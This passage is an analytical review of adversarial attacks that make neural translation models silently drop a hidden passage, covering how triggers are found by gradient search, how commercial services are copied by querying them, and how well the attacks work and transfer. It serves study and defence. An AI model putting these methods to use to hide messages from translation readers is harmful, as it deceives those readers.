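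Two studies got different results from changing the lengths of texts in the training data. In *Investigating Length Issues in Document-level Machine Translation*, Peng, Bawden and Yvon (2024) found that quality falls as the input gets longer and that earlier sentences are translated better than later ones. Changing the mix of document lengths in training helped only marginally. In *Doc2FRC*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) cut documents into chunks of 256 to 512 tokens for both training and translation. With two 7-billion-parameter language models, this worked better than training on whole documents. The two findings are compatible, since Wang and colleagues also shortened the texts that the model had to translate. However, they set out to fix repetition and declining quality, and their scores don't measure omissions separately.

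*When Do Agents Help?* (2026), a paper on matching ancient texts with their translations, cites earlier work in which the lengths of a model's fine-tuning examples limited how much it could reliably write. It also reports that an output can end early simply by reaching the service's token limit, as when one request involving a whole Pali discourse used up all 65,536 output tokens.

None of this work tests a trigger, and the documents it uses are much longer than the texts in the attacks. The innocent sentences in the 2024 experiments averaged 26 or 27 tokens, and the main hidden passages had at most 11 words. Current models can translate texts of that length well, so their difficulties with long documents are weak evidence that a trigger would work on them.

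### What could make a single word matter

The length bias and the tendency to stop after one sentence can't explain why adding a one-word trigger makes a passage disappear, because both are present without the trigger and one word hardly changes the length of the text. They can explain why a trigger with a small effect might be enough to make the model stop. If the end token already has a probability of 0.2 after the first sentence, the trigger must multiply the odds of stopping by about nine to raise that probability to 0.7. If the probability started at 0.001, the trigger would have to multiply the odds by more than 2,000.

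Sadrizadeh and colleagues also found that long passages were harder to drop than short ones, which counts against the length bias as the main cause. If the main cause were low probabilities adding up over many tokens, long passages should be easier to drop, as in the nine-token example. The result suggests that the model's choice at the sentence boundary matters more than the score of the whole translation, and that the model is less likely to stop there when more text is left to translate.

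An explanation of the trigger itself must account for why particular words have this effect. The model may associate those words with truncated training pairs. The trigger could also change how the encoder represents the hidden passage. The numbers the encoder produces for each source token depend on the surrounding tokens, so a trigger could make the passage after it resemble text that needs no translation. A trigger could also draw the decoder's attention away from the passage.

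A trigger might even disrupt how the model tracks length. Shi and colleagues describe earlier work on a recurrent network in which a single unit kept a count of the source words as the network read them, then counted back as it wrote. The end token became probable when the count returned to zero. *Length Representations in Large Language Models* (2025) describes changing internal values related to output length in language models, and extreme settings made some summaries end abnormally early. A trigger that shifted such values could have the same effect, but nobody has shown that one does.

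The attack papers don't settle why a model stops early, because their methods work equally well whatever the cause. Wallace et al. and Sadrizadeh et al. both search for tokens that make the original translation as probable as possible. Raising the end token's probability from 0.2 to 0.7 improves the search's score by about 1.25 (the logarithm of 3.5) regardless of what happened inside the model to raise it, so a successful trigger proves only that the model has some weakness.

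An experiment could narrow this down. It would need an open model, such as the English-to-French Marian model from the 2024 attack, and innocent sentences and hidden passages with triggers that work. Researchers would prepare three versions of each text: the two parts joined directly, joined by the trigger, and joined by an ordinary word that isn't a trigger. The first version matters because the main results in both papers cover only texts with a trigger, and a model trained on single sentences might drop some second sentences even without one.

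The researchers would then make the decoder write the translation of the innocent sentence in all three cases, so that it reached the same point each time, and measure the probability of the end token there. If this is high only with the trigger, the trigger is responsible. They could also record how much attention the decoder gives to the hidden passage at that step, but this would only be suggestive. As Tu and colleagues point out, the encoder's numbers for one word also contain information about its neighbours, so the attention weight on a word doesn't show how much of it the decoder has translated.

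Intervening in the model would be more informative. The simplest way is to forbid the end token for one step and let the decoder continue. If it then translates the hidden passage correctly, the model still had the information and the trigger mainly affected the decision to stop. If it writes nonsense or repeats the first sentence, the trigger has probably damaged the model's representation of the passage. The researchers could also copy the encoder's numbers for the hidden passage from the version without the trigger into the version with it. If that restored the missing translation, the trigger must have worked by changing those numbers.

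To test the explanations that involve training data, researchers would have to train new models. They could train one without truncated pairs, another on joined sentences as in Variš and Bojar's experiment, and a third with Shi and colleagues' separate end tokens. They would have to search for new triggers on each model, since an old trigger might fail simply because the model is different. If triggers became much harder to find after one of these changes, that would be good evidence that the corresponding cause contributes to the attack.

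## How do attackers find a trigger?

Attackers find triggers with an automatic search. The search starts with arbitrary tokens placed after the innocent text, measures how far the model is from producing the output the attacker wants, and repeatedly changes the tokens to reduce that distance.

Both main attacks measure this distance in the same way. The attacker first translates the innocent text alone and records the output, y₁ to yₘ. Then the attacker gives the model a longer source text x′, which includes the trigger, and computes how improbable the recorded output has become:

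L = −log P(y₁ | x′) − log P(y₂ | x′, y₁) − … − log P(end | x′, y₁, …, yₘ).

This is the cross-entropy loss, which developers also use to train translation models. An attack keeps the model fixed and changes the text, which is the reverse of training. The loss would be zero if the model were certain to produce the recorded output and then stop.

The attacker calculates the loss by supplying the recorded output and getting the probabilities of all its tokens in one run, without generating a translation. But a low loss doesn't guarantee success, because the decoder may still select a different token at some step and continue from there. The attacker has to translate the finished text to know whether the passage is gone.

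### Why a gradient can't simply point to a word

A model turns each token into an embedding, a fixed list of numbers it has learned for that token. The gradient of the loss shows which small changes to those numbers would lower the loss. Someone attacking an image classifier can apply such changes directly, because pixel values can be altered slightly and remain valid. But a slightly altered embedding almost never matches any token, so the attacker can't enter it as text.

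Trying every possible trigger of several tokens would take too long. The vocabulary that Wallace and colleagues used for English and German had 32,768 tokens, which allows about 4 × 10³¹ different triggers of seven tokens. Testing every replacement for even one token would take 32,768 runs of the model. *CamoDocs* (2026), which describes an attack on language models that look up documents, cites this amount of computation as its reason for estimating the effect of a replacement instead of measuring it.

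The estimate comes from Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, who attacked a news classifier that reads text one character at a time. In a story about the hundredth birthday of Soweto, changing "mood" to "mooP" moved the classifier's answer from "World" to "Sci/Tech", with 95% confidence. To find such changes, they treated the loss as if it were a straight line near the current text. If e is the current token's embedding, e′ is the replacement's, and g is the gradient, then

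new loss ≈ old loss + (e′ − e) · g.

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding the results. One forward and one backward pass through the model give the old loss and the gradient. The estimate for each possible replacement then takes only some multiplication and addition.

Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou applied the method to translation in *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation* (2018), with attacks that remove or insert a single word. Outside security, *ADAPT* (2026) describes a search of this kind for texts that strongly activate a chosen feature inside a language model, which helps researchers work out what the feature does.

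An attacker who wants to cause an omission has more freedom than most, because a trigger is added to the text and doesn't have to keep the meaning of a word it replaces. When Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked a classifier of film reviews and required each new word to preserve the meaning, they could build only 41 examples, from 2% of the reviews the classifier had classified correctly.

### Phrases that work on any input

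The suffix dropper builds on earlier work by its first author. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) looked for phrases that would cause the same error in any text. To find such a phrase, the attacker minimises the average loss over many texts, which rules out tokens that help with one text but hurt on most others.

One of their phrases, "zoning tapping fiennes", reduced a classifier's accuracy on positive film reviews from 86.2% to 29.1% when placed before the text. Longer triggers worked better but are easier to notice. A one-word trigger reduced accuracy to 46%, and a ten-word trigger reduced it to 13%. The researchers also repeated the search from different random starting points and ended with a similar loss each time, so a model can have several effective triggers. If the same is true of translation models, a service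 that blocks one published phrase will still be vulnerable to others.

A universal phrase is more dangerous than one built for a single text because one person can run the search and pass the phrase on to others, who need no technical skill or access to the model to use it.

In an appendix, Wallace and colleagues compared two ways of using a gradient to choose a new token. The first was the straight-line estimate. The second was to move the embedding a small step in the direction that lowers the loss and then switch to the nearest real token. The estimate reached good triggers faster, so they used it for all their 2019 experiments. The suffix dropper also uses the straight-line estimate, but NMT-Obfuscator uses a version of the second method.

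*Universal Adversarial Suffixes Using Calibrated Gumbel–Softmax Relaxation* (2025) applies a third method, which neither omission attack uses, to language models on tasks such as judging sentiment. The attacker replaces each token of the trigger with an adjustable blend of tokens, which makes it possible to follow the gradient freely, and converts the blends into real tokens at the end.

### How the suffix dropper builds its phrase

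Wallace and colleagues began by adding seven random tokens to the end of each text in a batch. They computed the loss against each text's original translation and averaged the gradients over the batch. This gave one gradient for each of the seven positions, showing which changes would help the attack on most of the texts at once.

They then estimated the effect of putting each vocabulary token at each position. Since the current token is the same in all these comparisons, its embedding doesn't affect the ranking, and the best replacement is the token with the smallest value of e′ · g.

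The estimate is only a guide. *GlitchMiner* (2024), which presents a method for finding tokens that make language models misbehave, points out that straight-line estimates are most accurate close to the current token, and a replacement may be far from it. Wallace and colleagues therefore ran the model with each of the 50 most promising tokens at each position and kept the single replacement with the lowest loss. This takes 350 tests per round, while testing every token at every position would take more than 229,000. They found that testing at least ten tokens was critical for strong results.

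They repeated this round by round. In Wallace's published code, the same program also runs their attack that changes the translation as much as possible, and the user switches between the two attacks with one option.

The search, as the paper describes it, adds the trigger (w) but no hidden passage (t). It therefore looks for a phrase that satisfies f(x + w) = f(x), although the attacker wants f(x + w + t) = f(x). If a model skipped the trigger and carried on translating, the first equation would hold but the second would not, because the hidden passage would appear in the translation. In practice, Bing usually dropped the hidden passage as well. This may be because the easiest way for the copy to leave out seven junk tokens at the end of a text was to stop translating before them, which would also leave out anything after them.

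The loss does not reward natural wording, so the resulting phrase was "kostenfrei übrigens categories ņstrian hl SM". The comma before it may well be part of the trigger, because it appears in both published examples, once with an odd space before it, and the phrase itself has only six pieces.

An attacker chooses a trigger token by token but has to submit it as ordinary text, which the service may split into different tokens. In their 2019 attack on a language model, Wallace and colleagues handled this by turning the trigger back into text and splitting it again each time they replaced a token. The problem rarely mattered for triggers of three to six tokens. Bing's vocabulary is private, and Bing may split "ņstrian" differently from the copy, but the trigger still worked on Bing.

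### Copying a commercial translator

The search needs gradients, so Wallace and colleagues ran it on their imitation model of Bing. To build this model, they collected Bing's German translations of the roughly 4.5 million English sentences in a public translation dataset. They then trained a large Transformer on the sentence pairs as if humans had translated them. They copied Google's and Systran's systems in the same way.

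The copies translated about as well as the originals. On a test set of news, Bing scored 32.9 and its copy 32.4 on BLEU, a 0-to-100 measure of how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one.

For an attacker, it matters more that the copy behaves like the service, including its mistakes. When the outputs of Bing and its copy were compared with each other, the BLEU score was 67.7. In a smaller German-to-English experiment, two models trained on identical data from different random starting points scored 62.1 against each other. These figures come from different languages and texts, so they are only roughly comparable. The Systran copy also reproduced one of Systran's errors, translating "boson" in the phrase "extraordinarily banal boson" into German as "Sohn" (son). The copies of Google and Bing correctly translated it as "Boson".

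The attacker doesn't need to know how the service works. In the German-to-English experiment, the researchers trained a Transformer to stand in for the service and then copied it. The original scored 34.6 BLEU, and a copy with a different network design, trained on three times as many sentences from an unrelated source, scored 33.8.

Collecting the translations was also affordable. Wallace and colleagues estimated that sending all 4.5 million sentences through the official channels would cost $12,803 at Google or $6,000 at Bing at 2020 prices. Using the free demonstration page instead would take about 6,200 hours of machine time, which they priced at roughly $10. These figures exclude the cost of training the copy.

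An attacker could skip the copying and build triggers on any translation model trained for the same languages. When Wallace and colleagues tried this against Google with another of their attacks, it worked about half as often as with the copy.

They also proposed a defence in which the service generates 100 alternative translations for each request, discards those that differ too much from its normal output, and returns the one that would most mislead a model being trained to copy the service. In one setting this lowered the copy's score from 34.5 to 32.7, but the service's own score also fell, from 34.6 to 33.8. The defence made attacks transfer less often but didn't stop them, and it would slow down every translation.

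Later researchers have looked for simpler stand-ins. In *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) assume that the attacker has only 50 texts and the system's outputs for them. They sort these into a few broad groups, train a small classifier to predict the group, and use it to choose which words to change. They extended the method to translation and lowered translation quality. Such a classifier would be little use for omission, though. It can't supply the loss that both omission attacks minimise, because it has no end-of-sequence token and assigns no probability to a particular translation.

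### How NMT-Obfuscator picks its word

Sadrizadeh and colleagues adapted a method that part of the same team had used a year earlier to force chosen words into translations. That attack, which Sadrizadeh, Dabiri Aghdam and colleagues (2023), in *Targeted Adversarial Attacks against Neural Machine Translation*, describe, moves embeddings along the gradient and then looks for real tokens nearby. NMT-Obfuscator does this for a single token between the innocent text and the hidden passage, both of which stay fixed:

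1. The program picks a random token and puts its embedding between the two parts.
2. It computes the loss against the original translation and moves the embedding a small step in the direction that lowers it.
3. It finds the 20 tokens whose embeddings point most nearly in the same direction as the moved one, a measure known as cosine similarity.
4. It puts each of the 20 into the text and keeps the one that makes the whole text least surprising to GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI.
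5. It translates the text with that token. If the output is close enough to the original translation, the search ends. If not, it returns to step 2, for at most 100 rounds.

Two translations are "close enough" if their edit distance is at most five, meaning that one can be turned into the other by inserting, deleting or replacing no more than five tokens. Unlike the search for the suffix dropper, this search includes the hidden passage from the start and checks the translation the model produces.

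Step 4 doesn't quite follow the paper's formula, because the published procedure never checks the limit β on how surprising the text may be. It picks the most natural of 20 candidates, even if all 20 are odd.

The program also never moves the embedding onto the word it has chosen. If the translation hasn't changed enough, the next round continues from the same point between words. This lets small steps add up until the search reaches new neighbouring words. If the embedding returned to a real token every time, a small step might lead straight back to the same token. However, the gradient is calculated at a point that matches no real word, and nearby words may affect the translation differently. The 2023 attack did move the embeddings onto real tokens, except when that would have produced a sentence it had already tried.

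### One round with invented numbers

Suppose the innocent text is "The museum is closed." and the hidden passage is "The meeting is at noon." The trigger is currently "lamp", and the loss is 6.0. The vocabulary has five words, and each embedding has two numbers instead of the hundreds in a real model. The gradient at "lamp" is (0.5, −1.0), so lowering the first number or raising the second should reduce the loss.

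| Word | Embedding | Estimated loss | Tested loss | Similarity to moved embedding | GPT-2 loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| lamp (current) | (1.0, 0.0) | – | 6.0 | 0.83 | – |
| whereof | (0.8, 0.6) | 5.3 | 4.6 | 1.00 | 5.1 |
| but | (0.6, 0.8) | 5.0 | 5.2 | 0.94 | 3.8 |
| seven | (−0.6, 0.8) | 4.4 | 5.8 | −0.06 | – |
| green | (0.0, −1.0) | 6.5 | – | −0.55 | – |

The suffix dropper's method starts with the estimates. Replacing "lamp" with "but" changes the embedding by (−0.4, 0.8). Multiplying by the gradient gives −0.4 × 0.5 + 0.8 × (−1.0) = −1.0, so the estimated loss is 5.0. "Seven" has the best estimate, 4.4, but it lies far from "lamp", where the straight-line estimate is unreliable, and its tested loss is 5.8. If the program tests the words with the three best estimates (instead of 50), it picks "whereof", which has the lowest tested loss. If it had simply picked the word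 with the best estimate, it would have chosen "seven" and barely reduced the loss.

NMT-Obfuscator moves the embedding instead. With a step size of 0.5, the new position is (1.0, 0.0) − 0.5 × (0.5, −1.0) = (0.75, 0.5). This example considers only the two nearest words, "whereof" and "but", instead of 20. "Whereof the meeting is at noon" makes no sense, so GPT-2 ranks "but" higher, and the program translates the text with that word. In this example, the translation still mentions the meeting and is seven edits away from the original. The search then continues from (0.75, 0.5). It tests only the word that GPT-2 ranks highest, so it never measures the loss for "whereof", which is lower.

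### The "Although" example

For the text about the NSA's website and the password, the search ended with the trigger "Although". The Marian model's French translation of the news is the same with and without the addition, except that the phrase for "online server trackers" has "serveurs" in the first translation and "serveur" in the second. This one-letter difference is well within the limit of five edits.

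The wording of the hidden sentence probably helped. "The password is 1234, do not share it with anyone" joins two main clauses with only a comma, which many teachers would mark as an error. Adding "although" makes the first clause subordinate, so the comma becomes correct. GPT-2 responds to patterns like this, and no other step checks whether the "although" makes sense.

An attacker could find a one-word trigger without the gradient by translating the text once with every token in the vocabulary. With 32,000 tokens, this would take 320 times as many translations as a full run of 100 rounds. That is a lot of computation for thousands of test sentences but manageable for one important message, and it would find every word that works. NMT-Obfuscator tries far fewer tokens, so it may fail even when a suitable word exists. Sadrizadeh and colleagues found that extra rounds stopped helping after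 about 100, which could mean that no more triggers existed or that the search kept returning to the same neighbours.

### One phrase for every text, or one word for each

| | Suffix dropper | NMT-Obfuscator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger | Seven tokens | One token |
| Fitted to | A batch of innocent texts | One innocent text and one hidden passage |
| Final choice of token | Lowest tested loss | Most natural of 20 neighbours |
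| Published triggers | Junk in English and German | "Although", "this" |
| Access | Full access to a copy, outputs only from the service | Full access to the model under attack |
| To hide another message | Reuse the phrase | Search again |

NMT-Obfuscator assumes more access than most attackers of a commercial service would have. Anyone can download the Marian models, but DeepL keeps its model private, so Sadrizadeh and colleagues probably found the word "this" using an open model and then tried it on DeepL. The suffix dropper takes much more preparation because someone has to build the copy first, but after that the phrase takes no further work to use.

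A fixed phrase is also easier to stop. A service that knows about "kostenfrei übrigens categories" can reject any text containing that phrase, but it can't reject every text containing "although".

A universal phrase can look like ordinary language. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) produced phrases that fooled classifiers on many inputs and looked natural to people. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) pursues the same aim for sentiment analysis, on the grounds that simple checks can catch nonsense strings like "zoning tapping fiennes". Neither paper tried to make a translator omit text, which may be harder because the attacker has to control a whole output instead of one label.

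Fitting a trigger to one text doesn't make it natural either. Sadrizadeh and colleagues ran the suffix dropper's search separately on each text. It succeeded about as often as their own attack, but GPT-2 assigned considerably lower probabilities to the resulting texts. The more natural wording of their attack therefore seems to come from its GPT-2 step, although the number of trigger tokens could explain part of the difference if the adapted search still used all seven.

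Newer methods can search for difficult wording without any gradients from the translator. In *Generating Adversarial Texts for Machine Translation via GRPO*, a language model writes several versions of a text, translators process them, and the model gets a higher reward for versions whose translations get poor automatic scores. Further rewards for grammar and similar meaning keep the text readable. If a translation loses a clause, the reward increases only if the omission worsens the score. When training went on too long, the model began to reuse the expressions that had brought the highest rewards, and the word "high" followed another "high" 1,965 times in its output. The model had come close to using a universal phrase rather than rewriting each text individually, and the phrase was unnatural despite the rewards for grammar.

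## How often do the attacks work, and how good is the evidence?

The best-known results of the two attacks are almost the same by coincidence, but they come from different kinds of tests. In 2020, Bing dropped the hidden passage from 76 of 100 test texts. That test used one fixed phrase, and people read the translations to check the results. In 2024, NMT-Obfuscator succeeded in 76% of its attempts against an open English-to-French model, using words fitted to each text, and a program judged which attempts succeeded.

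### The test on Bing

Wallace and colleagues wrote ten harmless openings, such as "Tennis is a racket sport that is played by many", and ten hidden passages, such as "the leaders meet tomorrow". They combined every opening with every passage, put the trigger in between, and had Bing translate the 100 texts into German. They counted an attempt as a success if Bing dropped both the trigger and the passage, or replaced them with only punctuation.

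Reading the output is the most direct way to check whether a passage is missing. The test is slightly lenient, because a German sentence followed by a row of stray commas would count as a success even though a reader might wonder about the commas. Wallace and colleagues don't say how many of the 76 successes had stray commas.

If the 100 texts were independent trials, the margin of error would be about eight percentage points. But they all combine the same ten openings and ten passages, so the uncertainty is larger. For example, if Bing translated two of the passages after every opening, those two would account for 20 of the 24 failures, and a different set of passages could have given a very different total. Wallace and colleagues published only the total, so we can't check whether this happened.

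The texts are also very similar in form. Each hidden passage has at most six words, and in the published list the openings have no full stop, so Bing received each text as one run-on sentence. We can't tell from this result what would happen to a hidden passage of 20 words, or to one that follows several properly punctuated sentences.

### The tests on open models

Sadrizadeh and colleagues used far more text. Their innocent texts were English news sentences from the 2014 WMT translation competition, 3,003 for French and 3,003 for German. They attacked two Marian models, one for each language, and the French output of mBART50, an open multilingual model. They chose five hidden passages for their negative connotations. An attack counted as successful if the translation was within five token edits of the translation of the innocent text alone. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded.

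| Hidden passage | Marian, French | Marian, German | mBART50, French |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "it's all fake" | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| "I planted the bomb" | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| "the secret code is HX532" | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.64 |
| "the revolution will begin at 6pm" | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| "the password is 1234, please do not share it with anyone" | 0.58 | 0.14 | 0.58 |
| Average | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
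| Average for the adapted suffix dropper | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.71 |

The last row covers the adapted version that searches for a separate trigger for each text, so it doesn't show how well a universal phrase works on these models. The Bing test is the only published evidence on that.

Longer passages were generally harder to drop. The German model dropped "it's all fake" in 70% of attempts but the 11-word password passage in only 14%. The researchers also tested increasingly long pieces of one long sentence, about a guarded entrance and a meeting outside the building, as the hidden passage. The attack succeeded less often against the French Marian model as the pieces got longer.

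Length only partly explains how often a passage is dropped. The same French model dropped the secret code less often than the much longer password passage, and far less often than the revolution passage, which is about as long as the code. Translation models often copy unusual strings like "HX532" directly into the output, which may make passages containing them harder to suppress.

A low success rate can also understate the risk, because it applies to one innocent text at a time and an attacker needs only one that works. An attacker who can check the translation before sending the message can rewrite the innocent part and search again. If each new text had an independent 14% chance of working, ten would give a 78% chance of at least one success. The attempts probably aren't fully independent, since some passages may still be translated after nearly any opening.

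### Could a translated passage count as dropped?

The limit of five edits can misclassify attacks in both directions. If the model drops the whole passage but the trigger also makes it rephrase six tokens of the rest of the text, the attack counts as a failure. But a translation with up to five extra tokens counts as a success, and "it's all fake" takes only about three or four tokens in French ("tout est faux"). A complete translation of that passage could therefore pass as an omission if the trigger added no more than one or two other tokens.

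To confirm that the passages were gone, Sadrizadeh and colleagues compared the translations with and without the attack using BLEU and BERTScore, a measure based on a language model. Average BLEU was between 0.95 and 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1. These averages must cover only the successful attempts. The German model failed the test for the password passage 86% of the time, and its BLEU score there could not be 0.99 if translations that included the password counted. The scores therefore partly repeat the success test, because any translation within five edits of the original will closely resemble it.

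The scores can still put a rough limit on how many full translations slipped through. The paper contains no such estimate, and the figures in the next three paragraphs are a separate calculation. Suppose the original translation has 27 tokens, which is the average length of the English sentences, and the new one repeats it exactly and adds three unrelated tokens at the end. BLEU takes the share of single tokens in the new translation that also occur in the old one, does the same for sequences of two, three and four tokens, and combines the four shares:

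(27/30 × 26/29 × 25/28 × 24/27)^(1/4) ≈ 0.89.

With four extra tokens, the result is about 0.86. The reported average for "it's all fake" against the French Marian model is 0.96. The average could still be that high if as many as 30% to 40% of the successes were full translations with three or four extra tokens, and the rest reproduced the original translation perfectly.

The true share is probably much smaller, because harmless changes also lower BLEU. Replacing one token in the middle of a 27-token translation gives a score of 0.90, about the same as adding three tokens at the end. The change from "serveurs" to "serveur" in the NSA example is one such replacement. But BLEU can't distinguish a passage that is still there from a small change of wording, so the averages don't rule out some false successes.

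The three longer passages largely avoid the problem, since a full translation of any of them, together with the trigger, would almost certainly need more than five tokens. On these three, the average success rate is 0.64 for the French Marian model, 0.36 for the German one and 0.66 for mBART50, so the attack clearly works on these models. However, the five-edit allowance may exaggerate the effect of length, because it can raise the success rate only for the shortest passages. The shortest piece in the guarded-entrance experiment, "The main entrance", is also short enough to be affected.

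A program could have checked the short passages more directly by searching the French translations for words like "faux" or "bombe". Having a person read a few hundred of the translations, as in the Bing test, would have been better still.

### What happens without a trigger?

Neither team says how often the models would have dropped the passages anyway. Wallace and colleagues did run this kind of comparison for another of their attacks, which made Systran mistranslate texts by adding the German word "Siehe" ("see") seven times to the end of each. The new translations scored only 5.46 BLEU out of 100 against Systran's original ones. Adding seven random tokens instead gave scores of 62.2 for one set of tokens and 58.8 for another. The choice of words therefore mattered a great deal. Nobody has published the same comparison for the suffix dropper, so Bing might have dropped some of the 76 passages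 after any seven random tokens.

NMT-Obfuscator and the adapted suffix dropper search for triggers in different ways, but in the 2024 results their success rates never differ by more than five percentage points for any passage and model. Both searches may find nearly all the triggers that exist, or so many words may work as triggers that the search method hardly matters.

There is some evidence that the search matters. Success rose noticeably as the program ran for more rounds, up to about 100, so the first words it tried must have failed on many passages. But trying more words also makes it more likely that one will work by chance. A fair comparison would test the same number of randomly chosen words, and it would include the two texts joined with no trigger.

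If the models often left out text without a trigger, the published success rates would exaggerate what the triggers do. An attacker could then hide a passage without searching for a trigger, and ordinary users would be losing sentences too.

### How natural do the texts sound?

Sadrizadeh and colleagues call perplexity their most important measure because they take a low score as evidence that the added word reads naturally. Average perplexity was about 93 to 105 for texts from their attack, depending on the target model, and 162 to 194 for texts from the adapted suffix dropper.

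This comparison favours the researchers' own attack, because they used GPT-2 to help choose its trigger words and then graded the finished texts with a larger version of GPT-2.

The paper also gives no perplexity for ordinary text. To know whether 105 is unusually high, we would need the scores for the news sentences alone and for the news sentences followed directly by the hidden passage. The second score matters because a confession to planting a bomb is surprising after most news items, whichever word joins the two.

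Perplexity is also a poor measure of how unlikely a single word is, because it averages over the whole text. In a text of 35 tokens, making one word a thousand times less probable raises the perplexity by only about 22%, if the probabilities of the other words stay the same. The suffix dropper's average perplexity against the French Marian model was 84% higher than NMT-Obfuscator's. One odd word could not easily cause a difference that large, so much of it may come from a longer trigger.

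The averages also differ oddly between models. For the password passage, NMT-Obfuscator's texts scored 96 against the French Marian model but 43 against the German one, even though both sets consist of English news followed by the same English passage. The most likely reason is that these averages, like the BLEU scores, cover only successful attempts. The German model dropped the passage so rarely that the successes may be an unusual group of sentences.

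The 2024 paper has no human ratings, which would be a better test. Some of the same researchers used human evaluation for an earlier attack, *TransFool* (2023), which lowers translation quality in general. In *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, Michel, Li and colleagues proposed a scale for such ratings. People score a pair of sentences from 0, if the meaning is completely different or one sentence is meaningless, to 5, if the meaning is essentially the same and both are well formed. They also found that BLEU agrees with human judgments less well than chrF, a score based on short sequences of characters.

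Their main point is that an attack on a translator proves little if it changes the meaning of the source text. Someone who replaces "he's very adversarial" with "he's very friendly" will get a different translation, but the translator has made no error. An omission attack adds meaning on purpose, so the scale would need adapting. Raters who see only the source text could say whether they understand the hidden passage and whether any of the wording seems strange.

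*Rethinking Targeted Adversarial Attacks For Neural Machine Translation* (2024) raises a similar problem with attacks that remove a chosen word from the translation. If an attacker surrounds the word with nonsense, the word may lose its meaning in the source text, and a translator that leaves it out has arguably made no mistake. The paper therefore requires attackers to leave the word unchanged and keep the rest of the text fluent and meaningful.

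Both omission attacks leave the hidden passage unchanged, and it is still easy to understand in the published examples. The Bing text fails the fluency requirement, but its omission still matters because a German reader would not learn when the revolution begins, as an English reader would.

### One example from DeepL

The 2024 evidence on commercial services is a single example, in which DeepL left out the passage that followed a news item about horse meat. DeepL added the words "de la distribution" only after the attack, and they match the English "low-cost distribution retailers", so the attack accidentally made the translation of the news item more complete.

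Sadrizadeh and colleagues don't say how many texts they tried on DeepL or how many failed, so their example shows that the attack could work there at least once, but not how often.

### Do triggers carry over to other translators?

Apart from the DeepL example, the 2024 paper has no results on transfer. All its success rates come from attacks on the same model that the program used in its search.

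The 2020 result is much more encouraging for attackers, because a phrase found using a copy of Bing worked on the real service 76% of the time. The other attacks in that paper transferred far less often. Wallace and colleagues reversed the meaning of a word by changing a few tokens in 77% to 88% of texts against their copies of Google, Bing and Systran, but only 12% to 23% of those successes also worked on the real services. Nonsense texts that still translate as a hostile sentence transferred 11% to 18% of the time.

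The suffix dropper may transfer better because its phrase has to work on many texts, so it can't depend on the quirks of one sentence. Or the researchers may have tried several phrases on Bing and published the best one. They don't say how many they tried, and they give no success rate for the phrase on the copy.

Translation models can share weaknesses even when neither was trained on the other's output. Wallace and colleagues trained two models on separate halves of a dataset, and 11.5% of the nonsense attacks built on one also worked on the other. In a similar test, 38% of the attacks built on a copy trained on its target's output also worked on the target. Their defence against copying reduced this to between 27% and 32.5%, depending on how much it altered the translations.

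In 2022, Merkhofer, Henderson and colleagues set a stricter test in *Practical Attacks on Machine Translation Using Paraphrase*. They attacked eight open systems that translate English into German, Czech or Chinese, using 1,418 pieces of English news. For each piece, a program produced up to 1,000 paraphrases and picked one that kept the English meaning while changing the translation as much as possible. A set of attacks counted as successful only if, on average, it damaged the translations more than it altered the English.

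Attacks built on one system and used on another succeeded for only two of the 56 possible pairings, or 16 when the researchers used human translations to help choose the paraphrases. Choosing paraphrases that worked on several systems at once also helped. Attacks built on seven of the eight systems succeeded against the remaining one in four of eight cases, or in seven with the help of human translations.

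The figure of two out of 56 is an average over a whole test set, but Merkhofer and colleagues found that 35% of the transferred attacks on individual texts met the standard, even without human translations. That figure matters more to someone with a single message to hide, although an attacker who can't see the victim's translation won't know which attacks worked.

Omission attacks may also depend less on human translations. Merkhofer and colleagues suspect that attacks built without such translations exploit one system's particular errors, for instance by making further changes where its translation was already wrong. An omission attacker only wants the second system to stop translating at the same place as the first.

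Three of the eight systems were the same mBART model translating into different languages, yet attacks built on one of the three transferred no better to the other two than to the remaining five. An attacker may therefore need to know the victim's language, because a trigger that hides a passage from German readers may do nothing in Czech, even on the same service.

*TransFool* also worked on models other than the one it was built on. *A Classification-Guided Approach for Adversarial Attacks against Neural Machine Translation* (2023) reports moderate transfer for an attack that pushes the translation into a different category. The researchers built the attack on the French Marian model and tried it on mBART50 and the German Marian model, which are also the models in the 2024 omission study. Attacks that changed the first translation more were more likely to transfer. But an omission attack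 is meant to leave most of the translation unchanged, so it's unclear whether that pattern would hold.

### Results on services as they are now

Neither omission attack seems to have a published replication, and there is no success rate for any translation service in 2025 or 2026. Wallace and colleagues told Google, Bing and Systran about the problem and their proposed defence, and the companies may have made changes since. Even if the 2020 phrase no longer worked on Bing, another phrase might. The researchers deleted their copies of the three services, so repeating the search would require training a new copy, though their code is public. The 2024 study would be much easier to repeat, because its code and the models it attacked are available.

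Results on live services can go out of date quickly. In *Translate your gibberish*, Chertkov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2023) looked for seven-letter strings that aren't Russian words but that DeepL, Google and Yandex translate into English words. They used only about 1,000 translations from each service and had no need for access to the models. Most of their Google results came from an old browser version that loaded an older version of the translator, and they could not fully reproduce those results in newer browsers.

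Chertkov and colleagues' DeepL results still held when they wrote their paper in 2023, and some of them resemble omissions. The researchers strung dozens of the nonsense words together, and DeepL turned them into long English texts. When they used DeepL to translate the English back into Russian, it sometimes returned only a few words, such as the Russian for "former employees of the company", and once returned nothing. But a blank translation is easy to notice, and the researchers weren't trying to keep one part of the text while hiding another.

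## What other attacks delete content, and do they reach newer systems?

The suffix dropper and NMT-Obfuscator remove whole clauses or sentences. Other attacks try to remove a single word, which can do as much damage if the word is "not".

### Single words

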